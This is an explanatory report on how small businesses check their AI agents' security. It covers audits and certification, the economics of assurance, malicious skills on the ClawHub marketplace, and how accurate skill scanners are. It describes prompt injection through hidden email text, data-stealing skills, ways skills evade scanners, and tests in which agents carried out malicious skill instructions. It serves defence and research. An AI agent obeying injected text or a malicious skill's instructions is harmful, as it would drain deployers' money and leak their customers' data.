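# Quality and incentives in the market for securing small businesses' AI agents

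## What small firms buy when they have an agent checked

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as email, files, databases or payments. An agent can send an email reply itself, whereas a chatbot only drafts one for a person to send. Small businesses now run agents built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers. The firm that puts an agent to work is its deployer. Few small deployers employ anyone who could judge whether an agent is safe, and a market has grown up to sell them that assessment. The sellers include makers of scanning software, small security consultancies, compliance platforms, accounting firms and certification bodies.

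A hypothetical deployer is an online shop with ten employees that sells kitchen equipment. Its agent reads customer email, looks up orders and issues refunds. When a customer writes that a pan arrived dented, the agent finds the order, refunds $60 and replies with an apology. Because the agent reads text from strangers, someone could send a complaint with an extra line in white letters at the bottom, telling the agent to refund the sender's last five orders as well. Security researchers use "prompt injection" to mean text in a web page, email or file that an agent reads and wrongly obeys as an instruction.

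### What the developer tests and what the shop controls

The large developers test their models before release, including for resistance to prompt injection, and publish the results in documents called system cards. The shop benefits from this work without paying for it, since a more resistant model is less likely to obey the white text. But the developer has never seen the shop's refund tool and does not know how much money it can move, so the shop, as the deployer, is responsible for those matters.

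Permissions limit what a fooled agent can do. If the shop caps each refund at $200, a malicious email that asks for five refunds can still cost it $1,000, so the shop also needs a cap on the total the agent may refund in a day. Credentials are the keys and passwords the agent uses. If an owner in a hurry gives the agent her own administrator key, the agent can export the whole customer list, which it never needs to do. A skill is an add-on package of instructions, and often scripts, that gives an agent a new ability. Even one that only prints courier labels may run with all the access the agent has. The shop needs logs to find out later which email led to which refund. It can also require human approval for refunds above, say, $100, which helps if the employee reads the request before approving it.

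An auditor who visits a deployer looks at much the same things. Under the *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, the auditor confirms that the deployer does not rely on its provider's audits alone. She checks that each account has only the access its task requires, that the deployer stores its keys securely and vets plug-ins before use, and that someone reviews the logs. She also looks for evidence of red teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it with the owner's permission.

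Some of the guidelines fit a ten-person shop badly. They call for an independent assessment at least once a year, overseen by a board committee or an equivalent body, so that the people who manage the AI do not control the assessment. In a shop that size, the person who set up the agent may well be the owner.

### How many small firms this concerns

The best public figures on AI use by firm size come from a survey that the US Census Bureau runs every two weeks. It asks businesses whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six most recent rounds, up to early October 2026:

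| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

The shop is in the 10–19 employee class, where a little over a fifth of firms use AI. That rate varies little with size among firms with fewer than 50 employees. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), AI use rose between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. These rates can't be reliably compared with earlier ones, because until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI "in producing goods or services", and the broader wording immediately raised the reported rates.

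These figures measure AI use in general. A firm that asks a chatbot to polish its newsletter answers "yes", and so does the shop with its refund agent. The U.S. Census Bureau has also run a longer supplement on AI, but the questionnaire, in *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), has no questions about agents as such or about safety checks. It mentions "virtual agents" only among its examples of AI. The item nearest to safety checks concerns vendors or consultants the firm used to install or integrate AI.

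This source gives no rate specific to agents, so the general rate is best read as a rough ceiling. The share of small firms with an agent that can move money is probably a good deal lower, because most adopters use AI for narrow purposes. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 57% of adopters used AI in three business functions or fewer, and that two thirds used it solely to assist with tasks. Its data come from about 117,000 responses, at a response rate of around 10%, and could be skewed if firms keen on AI were more likely to answer.

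*The New AI Divide* (2026), an analysis of the Census supplement by the office-space company WeWork, reports that 64.3% of AI-using firms had made no operational changes to accommodate AI, such as training, new workflows or new data practices. In the same supplement, 20.7% of firms with no plans to use AI gave privacy or security as a reason. Both results bear on demand for checking, because it looks as if many worried firms avoid AI and many of the firms that use it do so without much preparation.

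### The four products

A shop that decides to have its agent checked can buy four rather different things.

The cheapest option is an automated checker, a program that inspects an agent's code, settings or skills and lists suspected faults, much as a "lint" tool does for ordinary code. Related products monitor the agent while it runs. One of these, AgentMon Start, has a starting price of $15 per user per month, or $1,800 a year for ten users (Lagonsin, 2026, *Codenotary launches AgentMon Start for small businesses*). It records what agents access, do and spend, and the seller says that buyers need no dedicated security team. It is for agents that write software, so the shop could not simply use it on its refund agent, but the price gives a rough idea of what such monitoring costs.

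A consultant's review costs more because a person does the work. The consultant reads the settings, asks the owner how the agent fits into the business, and runs a red-team exercise, sending the agent hostile emails to see what it does. Only the red-team exercise would show directly whether the white text works.

In an attestation, a licensed accountant tests a firm's own description of its controls against records, then signs an opinion on whether the description is fair. In a certification, an outside body states that a product or firm meets a named standard. Some certifiers are accredited, meaning that another body has approved them.

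| Product | Who performs it | Evidence examined | Price and duration | What the buyer can show others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check | Software, run by the deployer or a marketplace | Code, settings and skills; in monitoring products, the agent's actions | From $15 per user a month for AgentMon Start; a scan takes minutes, monitoring is continuous | A scan result or activity record |
| Consultant's review or red team | A security consultancy | Settings and interviews; in a red team, the agent's responses to attacks | Fixed fee or individual quote; usually days to weeks | A private report, sometimes with a summary letter |
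| Attestation | A licensed accounting firm | The firm's description of its controls, and records that support it | Usually an individual quote; covers either a single date or a period of months | A signed report, normally for customers who ask |
| Certification | A certification body or authorised auditor | Policies and records; under some standards, technical tests as well | Usually an individual quote; weeks to months, with repeat audits to keep the certificate | A certificate, sometimes with an entry in a public register |

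Prices are much harder to compare towards the bottom of the table, where the seller sets the fee after learning the size of the job. This puts small buyers at a disadvantage because they have no earlier quotes to judge the fee against.

The same company may sell several of the four products. Sensiba, an accounting and advisory firm, offers SOC 2 attestations, certification to ISO standards and penetration testing (attacks on ordinary computer systems with the owner's permission). It also has provisional approval to audit against AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. Schellman, an audit firm, describes itself as the first authorised auditor for AIUC-1 and also certifies to ISO/IEC 42001. An owner who asks such a firm for "an audit" could get any of three products, only some of which involve testing the agent.

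### The standards behind them

Six documents or programmes come up repeatedly in sellers' offers and in public guidance:

- The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for software makers, lists ten classes of attack and failure, among them hijacked goals and misused tools.
- NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) is a programme of the US standards agency that produces voluntary guidelines, supports shared protocols and funds research on agent identity and security.
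- ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI.
- The Cloud Security Alliance's auditing guidelines for AI customers tell an auditor what to examine at a deployer.
- SOC 2 is an attestation on a service company's general controls, such as those over security and confidentiality.
- AIUC-1 is a certification standard for agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also approves the auditors who apply it.

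For the shop, the important difference is between testing what the agent does and inspecting what the firm has written down. ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 are checks of paperwork, and an auditor could complete either without sending the refund agent an email. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines are mostly paperwork too. The five steps in their item on security boundaries for agents cover a usage policy, staff training, an approval process, monitoring of use, and documentation from vendors. Other items require regular red teaming, but the deployer arranges the attack and the auditor reads the results.

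AIUC-1 includes tests of behaviour. When KPMG (2026) announced a certificate for one of its own agent platforms, it reported more than 900 technical tests, including some for prompt injection. A red team can use the OWASP list to plan its attacks, but the list itself contains no tests. NIST's initiative offers nothing that a shop could pass or fail, but one of its stated aims is security evaluations that let consumers compare products, which would be useful to small firms.

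Paperwork can reveal problems that behavioural tests miss. Suppose the shop's agent holds the owner's administrator key but has never used it. A tester could send a thousand hostile emails about refunds and miss the problem, while an auditor who asks for a list of credentials would find it in ten minutes. Behavioural test results also go out of date quickly, because they apply only until the shop changes the model, rewrites the agent's instructions or installs a new skill.

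The boundaries between these products are also changing. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported in October that the American accountants' professional body, which governs SOC 2, had joined with AIUC to offer an assurance certification for AI systems and agents. The Cloud Security Alliance has linked AIUC-1 to its public registry, where buyers can look up assurances. Much of this serves companies that sell agents to large customers. A small shop may first see a certificate on its vendor's website. That certificate covers the vendor's product, not the refund limit the shop chose or the key the owner pasted in.

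### Why the buyer cannot tell a good check from a bad one

Even a shop that picks the right product can get a poor review, because two reviews with the same name can differ enormously in quality. The seller knows how much work went into the review, but the buyer does not. Economists call this information asymmetry, and George Akerlof worked out its consequences in 1970 in *The Market for "Lemons"*, with used cars as the example.

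Suppose that a thorough review is worth $10,000 to the shop and costs the reviewer $8,000 to carry out. A shallow review is worth $1,000 and costs $500. Half the sellers are of each kind, and buyers know this proportion but cannot tell which seller is which. A buyer will then offer at most the average value:

½ × $10,000 + ½ × $1,000 = $5,500

At that price a thorough reviewer loses $2,500 on every job and leaves the market, while a shallow one makes $5,000. Buyers eventually notice that only shallow reviewers remain and lower their offers to $1,000 or less. This is adverse selection, the tendency of a scheme to attract the worse sellers or applicants because outsiders cannot tell them from the better ones. The shop and a thorough reviewer lose a deal at $9,000 that would have left each of them $1,000 better off.

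The outcome depends on the starting mix of sellers. If a share *q* of them is thorough, the average review is worth $1,000 + $9,000*q*. Thorough reviewers stay only if this average is at least $8,000, which requires *q* to be at least 7/9, or about 78%. At these costs, they will therefore stay in a market with some bad sellers, but not many.

Akerlof's model assumes that each seller's type is fixed, as a used car's quality is before the sale. A reviewer decides how hard to work after signing the contract, so the model understates the problem in the market for reviews. At a price of $10,000, a capable reviewer makes a profit of $2,000 by doing the job properly and $9,500 by skimming it. Fear of being caught would normally deter the reviewer from skimming. The buyer of a bad used car finds out within months, when the gearbox fails.

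A small shop's owner may never find out whether a security review was thorough. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term credence good in 1973 for a product whose quality the buyer cannot readily judge even after purchase, such as a repair that may have been unnecessary. Suppose the shop has a 2% chance of a serious loss in the year after a thorough review and a 5% chance after a shallow one. If the owner began with even odds that the review was thorough and the year passes without a serious loss, she should raise that probability only to 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.95), or 50.8%. She would learn more from a loss, but the reviewer could reply that even good reviews miss things, or that someone changed the settings afterwards.

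Sometimes a shop has its agent checked mainly to get a document it can show others. A wholesaler, for example, may ask for a certificate before it lets the agent place orders. If the wholesaler can't distinguish a demanding certifier from a lax one, either certificate wins the shop the same contract, and the lax one costs less. Under the auditee-pays arrangement, the firm being checked chooses and pays its checker, so a certifier that fails clients also risks losing them to one that passes them. The shop may know how shallow the check was, but the wholesaler doesn't, and shops with the worst agents gain the most from keeping that information from it.

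There are four standard remedies, and the same invented numbers give a sense of how far each might go.

Reputation works if bad reviewers acquire bad records, but this happens slowly for a small consultancy. If a consultancy does shallow reviews for twenty clients, and each client has an independent 5% annual chance of a loss, there is still a 36% chance that none of them has a loss in a year.

A warranty makes the reviewer pay for failure. Suppose a thorough reviewer promises the shop an amount *W* if a serious loss occurs within the year, and adds the expected payout, 2% of *W*, to her $10,000 price. She still earns $2,000 on average. A shallow reviewer who copies the offer earns an average of $9,500 minus 3% of *W*. He could earn $500 by selling openly shallow work, so copying is more profitable until *W* reaches $300,000. Cutting the chance of a loss by three percentage points is worth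 $9,000 only when the loss is about $300,000, so the warranty has to cover nearly all of it. Few small consultancies could credibly promise that much without an insurer's backing.

Licensing could raise the share of thorough sellers above the 78% needed to keep good reviewers in the market. An accountant needs a licence to sign a SOC 2 report, while a consultancy generally doesn't need one to review an agent. Licensing does less to prevent skimping, because a licence certifies the seller's competence but doesn't show how many hours they spent on a particular job.

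Liability works like a warranty imposed by law, and its strength depends on how much the reviewer could have to pay. Consultancy contracts often cap damages at the fee. With a $10,000 cap, shallow work adds $300 (3% of $10,000) to the reviewer's expected damages but saves him $7,500 in costs.

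## ClawHub: a marketplace that checks its own extensions

A shop that runs its agent on OpenClaw gets a free automated check of the skills (extensions) it installs, without having to order one. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, where it can run commands, change files and send data over the internet. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, first called it Clawdbot and then, briefly, Moltbot. According to VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026), a tricked agent can damage almost anything on the computer unless the owner confines it to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the machine. VirusTotal is a Google-owned service that runs files through dozens of antivirus programs.

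Most users find skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace. Each skill has a text file of instructions, which the agent reads when a task seems to call for it. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found code files in only about 10% of 67,453 skills, so a checker mostly has to judge written instructions.

### February 2026

The security company Snyk (2026) reported that in early February, publishing a skill on ClawHub required only an instruction file and an account at least a week old on GitHub, the code-hosting site. Publishers were adding more than 500 new skills a day, up from fewer than 50 in mid-January.

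Another security company, Koi, examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and called 341 of them malicious, a count Underhill reported on 3 February in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub* (2026). Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) attributes 335 of the skills to what looks like a single campaign. The attackers wrote professional-looking documentation and used its "Prerequisites" section to tell users to install another program first. That program stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Most of the skills were presented as tools for cryptocurrency traders or YouTube viewers, but 17 were presented as ways to connect the agent to Gmail, Google Calendar and similar services, which a small business might well want.

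VirusTotal published its own findings on 2 February. It had analysed 3,016 skills, found malicious characteristics in hundreds, and traced 314 to a single publisher. One of these offered Yahoo Finance data. No antivirus program flagged it, because the package contained almost no code and the malicious steps were in its setup instructions. VirusTotal ended its post by offering to build its analysis into ClawHub's publishing process.

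In February, OpenClaw announced a partnership with VirusTotal, under which a VirusTotal language model read each new skill. ClawHub automatically approved skills with a benign verdict, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It also re-scanned every active skill daily. OpenClaw warned in the announcement that the scanning was "not a silver bullet" and that a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe. By the time of the announcement, ClawHub had also added a way for signed-in users to report a skill, according to The Hacker News.

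On 16 February Koi updated its count to 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The malicious count had more than doubled, but the marketplace had nearly quadrupled in size, so the malicious share fell from 11.9% to about 7.7%. Some of the new malicious skills posed as security scanners.

### Why the published counts differ

Other researchers examined much the same marketplace and got very different numbers. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit, judged 49 of 2,556 skills "likely malicious". The table compares the main counts.

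| Source | Date of data (2026) | Skills examined | Skills counted | Share | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | Early February | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% | Malicious, each finding validated by a researcher |
| Koi | 16 February | Over 10,700 | 824 | About 7.7% | Malicious |
| Snyk | Early February | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% | Malicious, confirmed by hand |
| Snyk | Early February | 3,984 | 534 | 13.4% | At least one critical issue |
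| Snyk | Early February | 3,984 | 1,467 | 36.8% | Any security flaw |
| *ClawdPwned* | Early 2026 | 2,556 | 49 | 1.9% | Likely malicious, judged against a list of risks in language-model software |
| Koc and colleagues | 31 May | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% | "Malicious" verdict from ClawHub's own system |
| Koc and colleagues | 31 May | 67,453 | 25,504 | 37.8% | "Suspicious" verdict from the same system |

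Much of the spread comes from mixing malicious skills, which are built to do harm, with vulnerable ones, which may be honest work done badly. In a separate post, Snyk (2026) reported that 283 skills, or 7.1%, exposed passwords or keys, and stressed that these were working, popular skills and "not active malware". Yet Snyk's main post has 1,467 "malicious payloads" in its headline, while its text gives 1,467 as the number of skills with a flaw of any severity. Even a skill that only reads public web pages can count as flawed, since someone could plant a prompt injection in a page. Koi's 341 should be compared with Snyk's count of 76, not with the 1,467.

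That still leaves a large gap, probably because the companies differed in how much they confirmed by hand. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, a later paper by Snyk's Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, described 76 as an undercount. Snyk's automated checker for suspicious downloads had flagged 10.9% of ClawHub's skills, close to Koi's 11.9%. Nearly all the skills on Koi's list relied on such downloads, so the two companies may have been looking at much the same skills. The paper also lowered the share of ClawHub skills with hardcoded secrets, such as passwords written into the text, from 10.9% to 0.7%. The earlier figure was identical to the rate for suspicious downloads, so it could have been a copying error.

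Koi's figure also depends on how skills are counted. Koi counted 335 nearly identical skills from one campaign separately. Without them, its total would have been six, or 0.2% of the marketplace instead of 11.9%, so the higher figure mostly measures how busy one group of attackers was. An owner who picks well-known skills faces a different risk from one who picks at random, though Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that publishers can inflate download numbers.

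Researchers also disagree about whom a malicious skill has to harm. Koi looked for attacks on the person who installs the skill. *ClawdPwned* includes a skill that harms other people by manipulating Reddit votes through multiple accounts. ClawHub's system labelled a browser skill "malicious" when it was advertised as getting past websites' bot defences.

The fall from 11.9% in February to 0.3% in May is a poor measure of progress. By May, ClawHub had removed many bad skills, and thousands of new skills had made the remaining bad ones a smaller share of the total. The May labels also came from ClawHub's own automated system, and Koc and colleagues say they are not estimating how common malicious skills are.

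### How a skill gets its audit

ClawHub has changed the audit several times since February. In the first version a publisher's skill could appear before the scan had finished. By June, OpenClaw was describing a check that every skill must pass before publication. The current documentation, OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, describes roughly this sequence:

1. ClawHub takes in the skill's instructions, the permissions and settings it declares, its installation steps and all its files.
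2. SkillSpector, a scanner from the chip company NVIDIA, looks for risks such as hidden instructions, excessive permissions and a mismatch between what the skill claims and what it does. It combines fixed rules with a language model, and its findings are advisory.
3. A.I.G, a scanner from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, looks for patterns of vulnerability in the instructions. It cannot yet read compiled Python files, so for now ClawHub rejects any skill that contains them.
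4. ClawScan, ClawHub's own system, weighs these findings together with the files and any context from the publisher, and produces the risk analysis.
5. ClawHub puts the result on a public audit page. A separate Skill Card records who published the skill, where it came from and what it can do.

The main test is coherence, meaning whether a skill's description, contents and requested access fit together. A skill can request a lot of access and still get a good verdict if its purpose requires that access and the publisher discloses it. ClawScan uses a language model to make this judgement. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of the verdicts in the May data.

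VirusTotal no longer appears on the list. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Security Audits* listed it where A.I.G now appears, as a source of malware data for ClawScan. The change could matter a good deal, and the current version doesn't explain it. Among the 206 skills with a malicious verdict in May, Koc and colleagues found that VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. Among the 25,504 suspicious skills, SkillSpector flagged 75.3% and VirusTotal 12.7%. VirusTotal mainly recognises known malware in files, while SkillSpector assesses what the instructions would let an agent do. A.I.G also works on instructions, so it seems a closer substitute for SkillSpector than for VirusTotal. The documentation doesn't show what now checks files for known malware.

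The scanners' findings generally overlapped little. Of the skills flagged by at least one of the three scanners then in use, 81.9% were flagged by only one. Removing any scanner from such a set therefore loses warnings that the others don't produce.

### What "Pass" means

The audit page gives a skill both a risk level and an audit status. The risk level (Low, Medium or High) mainly describes how much power the skill has when someone uses it as intended. The audit status tells the user how to react:

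| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pass | No visible issue above low risk |
| Review | Read the findings first; the skill may be legitimate |
| Warn | A high-impact concern or warning sign |
| Malicious | Do not install |
| Pending or Error | No completed audit |

A skill that publishes posts to a company's social media account might be rated Review, with a risk level of Medium. That would mean ClawHub found no sign of bad intent, but the skill can take significant actions in the owner's name. The two ratings aren't fully separate, because "malicious signals" can also raise the risk level to High.

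The older system rated skills clean, suspicious or malicious, and three real cases illustrate the judgements involved. One skill rated clean copies meeting notes to the user's computer through an existing login. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, against an average of about 22 for clean skills, because it handles sensitive access, though it does so openly. A controller for Roku television devices, from a known OpenClaw maintainer, was rated suspicious because its author had not properly disclosed some of the ways it sends commands. ClawHub's *OpenClaw CLS Collector* (2026) is an audit page from March for a skill that connects OpenClaw to a Tencent cloud service. ClawScan found the skill's purpose coherent but rated it suspicious with medium confidence, because it asks users to paste secret keys into the chat and runs an installer downloaded from elsewhere.

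A Pass is a weaker assurance than the word suggests. ClawHub hides low-confidence findings from the public page, so a skill with "no visible issue" may still have findings that users can't see. The audit also covers only one version of a skill, and it mostly involves reading the skill rather than running it. None of the three scanners in the May data could fully observe what a skill does when an agent runs it. Koc and colleagues think that running skills in a sandbox and watching them would give the most accurate signal, but would be expensive and hard to do for a whole marketplace. OpenClaw tells users that an audit is no guarantee and that they should install only what they "understand and trust".

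### Five skills that stayed available

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked for harmful skills on ClawHub between February and May 2026, after the VirusTotal partnership had begun. It found five that ClawHub had not blocked. Two installed programs that steal data from Macs, and one of these had a Pass in May. A third delivered malware like that in the February campaign. The other two made money from the agent's position of trust. One answered questions about financial products with links that earned its publisher a commission, and the other had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency in a scheme that let its operator buy a new token first.

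After Unit 42 reported the skills, OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts behind them. The third case is the most awkward for the marketplace because another security company, JFrog, had publicly described that skill in March, and it was still available in mid-May. Better scanning would have helped, but so would following security news and acting on it.

Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so the five it found don't establish an error rate. The finding also applies to the audit before NVIDIA's scanner was added in June. ClawHub isn't the only marketplace with this problem. In *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer*, Zahn reports that a malicious skill was still listed on a rival site, skills.sh, after passing three scans.

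### Who gains from a strict audit

Unlike in an auditee-pays arrangement, ClawHub runs the audit and pays for it, and publishers can't shop around for a more lenient scanner. OpenClaw puts the cost at millions of language-model tokens (the units of text AI companies bill by) for thousands of publications a day.

ClawHub has its own interests, however. A marketplace is more useful with more skills, but it also needs users to believe that the skills are safe. Obvious malware creates little conflict between these aims, since blocking all 206 malicious skills in the May data would have removed 0.3% of the catalogue, while each one left up risked another embarrassing report. The aims conflict over the suspicious skills, which made up more than a third of the catalogue. Many of these are legitimate, and blocking them all would have driven away honest publishers, so ClawHub keeps them available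 with a label and lets the user decide.

The user also bears most of the losses if something goes wrong afterwards, whatever claims the law may allow. Under OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, ClawHub can hide listings and ban publishers, but it doesn't maintain or repair other people's skills. A shop may already have lost its customer list by the time ClawHub bans the publisher. Users also can't easily tell how well the marketplace does its job, because OpenClaw keeps faults in ClawHub's own service private by default. It promises to disclose them when there is evidence of real harm to users, including malicious content that reached them through a platform failure.

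Outside researchers supply much of the pressure on ClawHub, and the February reports quickly led to changes. These researchers also have products to promote, and high counts are good advertising for all of them. Koi used its report to introduce a skill that checks other skills, and Snyk recommended its own scanner. Unit 42's report lists Koi among Palo Alto's products, so Koi and Unit 42 are no longer independent of each other.

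Some of ClawHub's critics now help audit it. VirusTotal published its warning and then joined the audit. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) describes how the company ran A.I.G over nearly 50,000 ClawHub skills in April, and A.I.G is now part of the audit too. Tencent also runs SkillHub, a mirror of ClawHub for users in China. In March, Steinberger complained that heavy automated requests to ClawHub had raised his server costs. Tencent replied that SkillHub had drawn only about 1GB from ClawHub while serving 180GB to its own users, according to TechNode's *Tencent responds to OpenClaw SkillHub dispute* (2026). Because Tencent distributes the same skills, it shares some of ClawHub's reasons to want them to look safe.

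The May dataset is the best evidence that OpenClaw takes the problem seriously. Koc and his co-authors, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, published the scanners' results for the whole public catalogue, including the unflattering finding that the scanners rarely agree. Few private checkers publish that much, and outsiders can now test ClawScan's verdicts instead of taking them on trust.

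### Checking the installation itself

ClawHub's audit covers the skill itself, so every user would see the same result. OpenClaw has a separate command, `openclaw security audit`, which users run on the computer where the agent runs to check their own set-up.

The basic command reads the settings and files without changing them. According to OpenClaw's *Security CLI*, it reports risks such as a control interface that requires no password, powerful tools that strangers in an open chat could trigger, or a small language model with web access and no sandbox. With `--deep`, the command also tests the running system and loads extra checks from installed plug-ins.

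A third form, `--fix`, makes a fixed set of repairs. It restricts who can read sensitive files and changes common open group-chat settings so that only approved senders can reach the agent. It doesn't replace keys or passwords, switch off tools, change how the agent is exposed to the network or remove skills. An owner who runs it and sees no error could easily think it repaired more than it did.

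OpenClaw designed its default settings for a personal assistant with one trusted operator. The kitchen shop has ten employees and an agent that reads email from the public, so it doesn't fit that design well. The command reports some signs of shared use, but people who don't trust each other need separate installations to be isolated from one another.

### What the shop learns from a Pass

Suppose the shop runs its refund agent on OpenClaw and wants the skill that prints courier labels. The skill's page shows Pass and Low, which means ClawHub's system found that this version's contents match their description and detected nothing above low risk. This information is free and useful to someone who can't read code.

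A label skill that needs the courier account might well get Review and Medium instead, and a skill that issues refunds almost certainly would. She would then have to read the findings and decide for herself, which she didn't have the judgement to do in the first place. The audit's results are clearest for skills that can do little, which are mostly not the skills a business wants.

The Low rating describes the label skill only in its intended use. The skill may still run with all the agent's access. If the owner has pasted in the administrator key, which ClawHub has never seen, that access includes the key.

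| What the owner needs to know | ClawHub's audit | `openclaw security audit` |
|---|---|---|
| Do the skill's contents fit its description? | Checked | Not checked |
| Can someone reach the agent's controls without a password? | Not checked | Checked |
| Can other users of the computer read the agent's stored keys? | Not checked | Checked |
| Does the agent hold a key with more access to the shop's systems than it needs? | Not checked | Not checked |
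| Is there a daily cap on refunds? | Not checked | Not checked |
| Does the agent obey white text in a customer's email? | Not checked | Not checked |

If the owner knows to check, she can find the key's access and the refund cap in her shop software, but she needs a red-team exercise for the white text.

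## How accurate the automated checkers are

A Pass for the courier-label skill is only as reliable as the software behind it. Two rates describe a checker's accuracy. Recall is the share of bad skills it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless skills it flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a program that flagged everything would have perfect recall.

### Three ways to examine a skill

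Picture a dishonest label skill. It prints labels as promised, but it also sends every customer's name and address to a stranger's server.

A checker that matches fixed patterns compares the skill with a list of rules, each describing text or code that is common in attacks, such as a known malicious web address or a command that downloads a program and runs it straight away. This method is fast, gives the same answer each time and can point to the line that triggered the rule. But the dishonest skill may match nothing if the stranger's server is new and the upload uses ordinary commands. Instructions in plain English are a bigger problem. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for finding lost Bitcoin that tells the reader in plain English to download a program and run it first, so rules that look for commands had nothing to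 match.

A checker that traces data flow follows information through the code from where the program reads it to where it ends up. It could detect that addresses travel from the order file to a network connection, even if each step looks harmless. But an honest label skill also sends addresses over the network, to the courier, and the trace doesn't show which destination is legitimate. The method also needs code to trace, which most skills don't contain. In practice, it may add little to pattern matching. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, built a scanner called SkillFortify that uses both methods and tested it on 270 bad skills. The data-flow rule fired 44 times, always on a skill that the patterns had already caught. Bhardwaj had expected a benefit, and leaves open whether the method or the test set explains the result.

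A checker can also use a language model to judge the files. A model can interpret the plain-English instruction to run a program and recognize that a label printer has no reason to contact a second server. Its mistakes are mostly errors of judgement. Yang and colleagues tested checkers that use language models and found that in 64% to 90% of the cases where a checker missed a bad skill, depending on the checker, it had identified the harmful part but dismissed it or rated it too mild to block. A common reason was that the package itself contained no harmful code, only instructions to fetch some.

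Verdicts from a language model also change from one run to the next. In three runs on a set of real marketplace skills that were especially hard to classify, SkillSpector gave inconsistent verdicts for 57% of the skills and Tencent's A.I.G for 64%. ClawHub's audit uses both scanners, though not necessarily with the language model used in this test.

Most products combine methods, and how they combine them affects their errors. Cisco's open-source Skill Scanner adds the language model's findings to those from its rules, and the model can't remove any. Turning the model on therefore raised recall from 36% to around 90% in the same test, but also raised the false-positive rate from 12% to about 17%. SkillSpector lets the model remove findings. Its false-positive rate fell from 17% to 7% with one model and rose to 22% with another.

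All three methods examine a skill without running it, so they share some limitations. An attacker can keep a harmless file at a web address until the scan ends, then replace it with malware. A script can stay inactive until it finds a real password. And no scan of the files can show how the shop's own agent would react to them. In *AgentTrap*, Zhuang, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary tasks to do with malicious skills installed. With the same basic tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the attack in 17 of 91 tasks and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 in 75.

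### Flags that disappeared on closer reading

The largest study of marketplace scanning suggests that most flags are wrong. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) collected 238,180 distinct skills from GitHub and three marketplaces in early 2026. The marketplaces' own scanners had flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. These differences could reflect the skills themselves, but they could equally reflect how readily each marketplace's scanners flagged them.

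The scanners rarely agreed on which skills to flag. Five of them examined the same 27,111 skills from Skills.sh, and 8,402 skills were flagged by at least one. Of these, 6,032 (72%) were flagged by only one scanner and 33 by all five. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared the three scanners in use on ClawHub in June and found a similar pattern. They disagreed about 23,702 of 61,990 skills, and all three flagged 446.

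Holzbauer and colleagues then checked whether flagged skills made sense in the projects they belonged to. Many skills sit in a GitHub repository, the folder that holds a software project. A skill that reads passwords and runs system commands looks alarming by itself, but it's unremarkable in a project for managing servers. The researchers drew a random sample of 3,000 skill-and-repository pairs from skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own language-model classifier had flagged. They could download 2,887 of the repositories. They used a language model to assess, from extracts of each repository, whether the skill fitted the project and whether the project itself looked malicious. Only 15 pairs, or 0.52%, remained suspicious.

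A respectable repository is evidence of good faith but doesn't prove it. The model saw at most 100 lines from each of three project files, and the researchers acknowledge that a careful attacker could write a convincing project and hide the harmful part elsewhere. The 15 also included only skills that matched a suspicious-looking project, so a bad skill planted in an innocent project would probably not have counted. The same study found 121 skills whose listings pointed to seven abandoned repositories. An outsider could have taken over one of these by registering the old account name, and would then have controlled a listing that users already trusted.

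Two researchers checked a small sample by hand and judged all 18 available repositories benign. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because even if one in ten repositories were malicious, there would be a 15% chance of finding none in a sample of 18.

The 0.52% also leaves out ClawHub, the marketplace with the highest flag rate and the one that attackers had targeted in February. ClawHub hosts its skills itself, so there were no repositories to examine. Its audit has also changed since then, so the 46.8% comes from a system that no longer exists. The newer scanners still flag many skills. In about 85,000 ClawHub audit reports that Yang and colleagues collected, SkillSpector recommended against installing 45.8% of the skills, and A.I.G had high-risk findings for 28%, though neither scanner determines the final verdict. The study that produced the 0.52% is good evidence that most flags don't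 point to attacks, but the figure is a poor estimate of how many do.

### Tests with known answers

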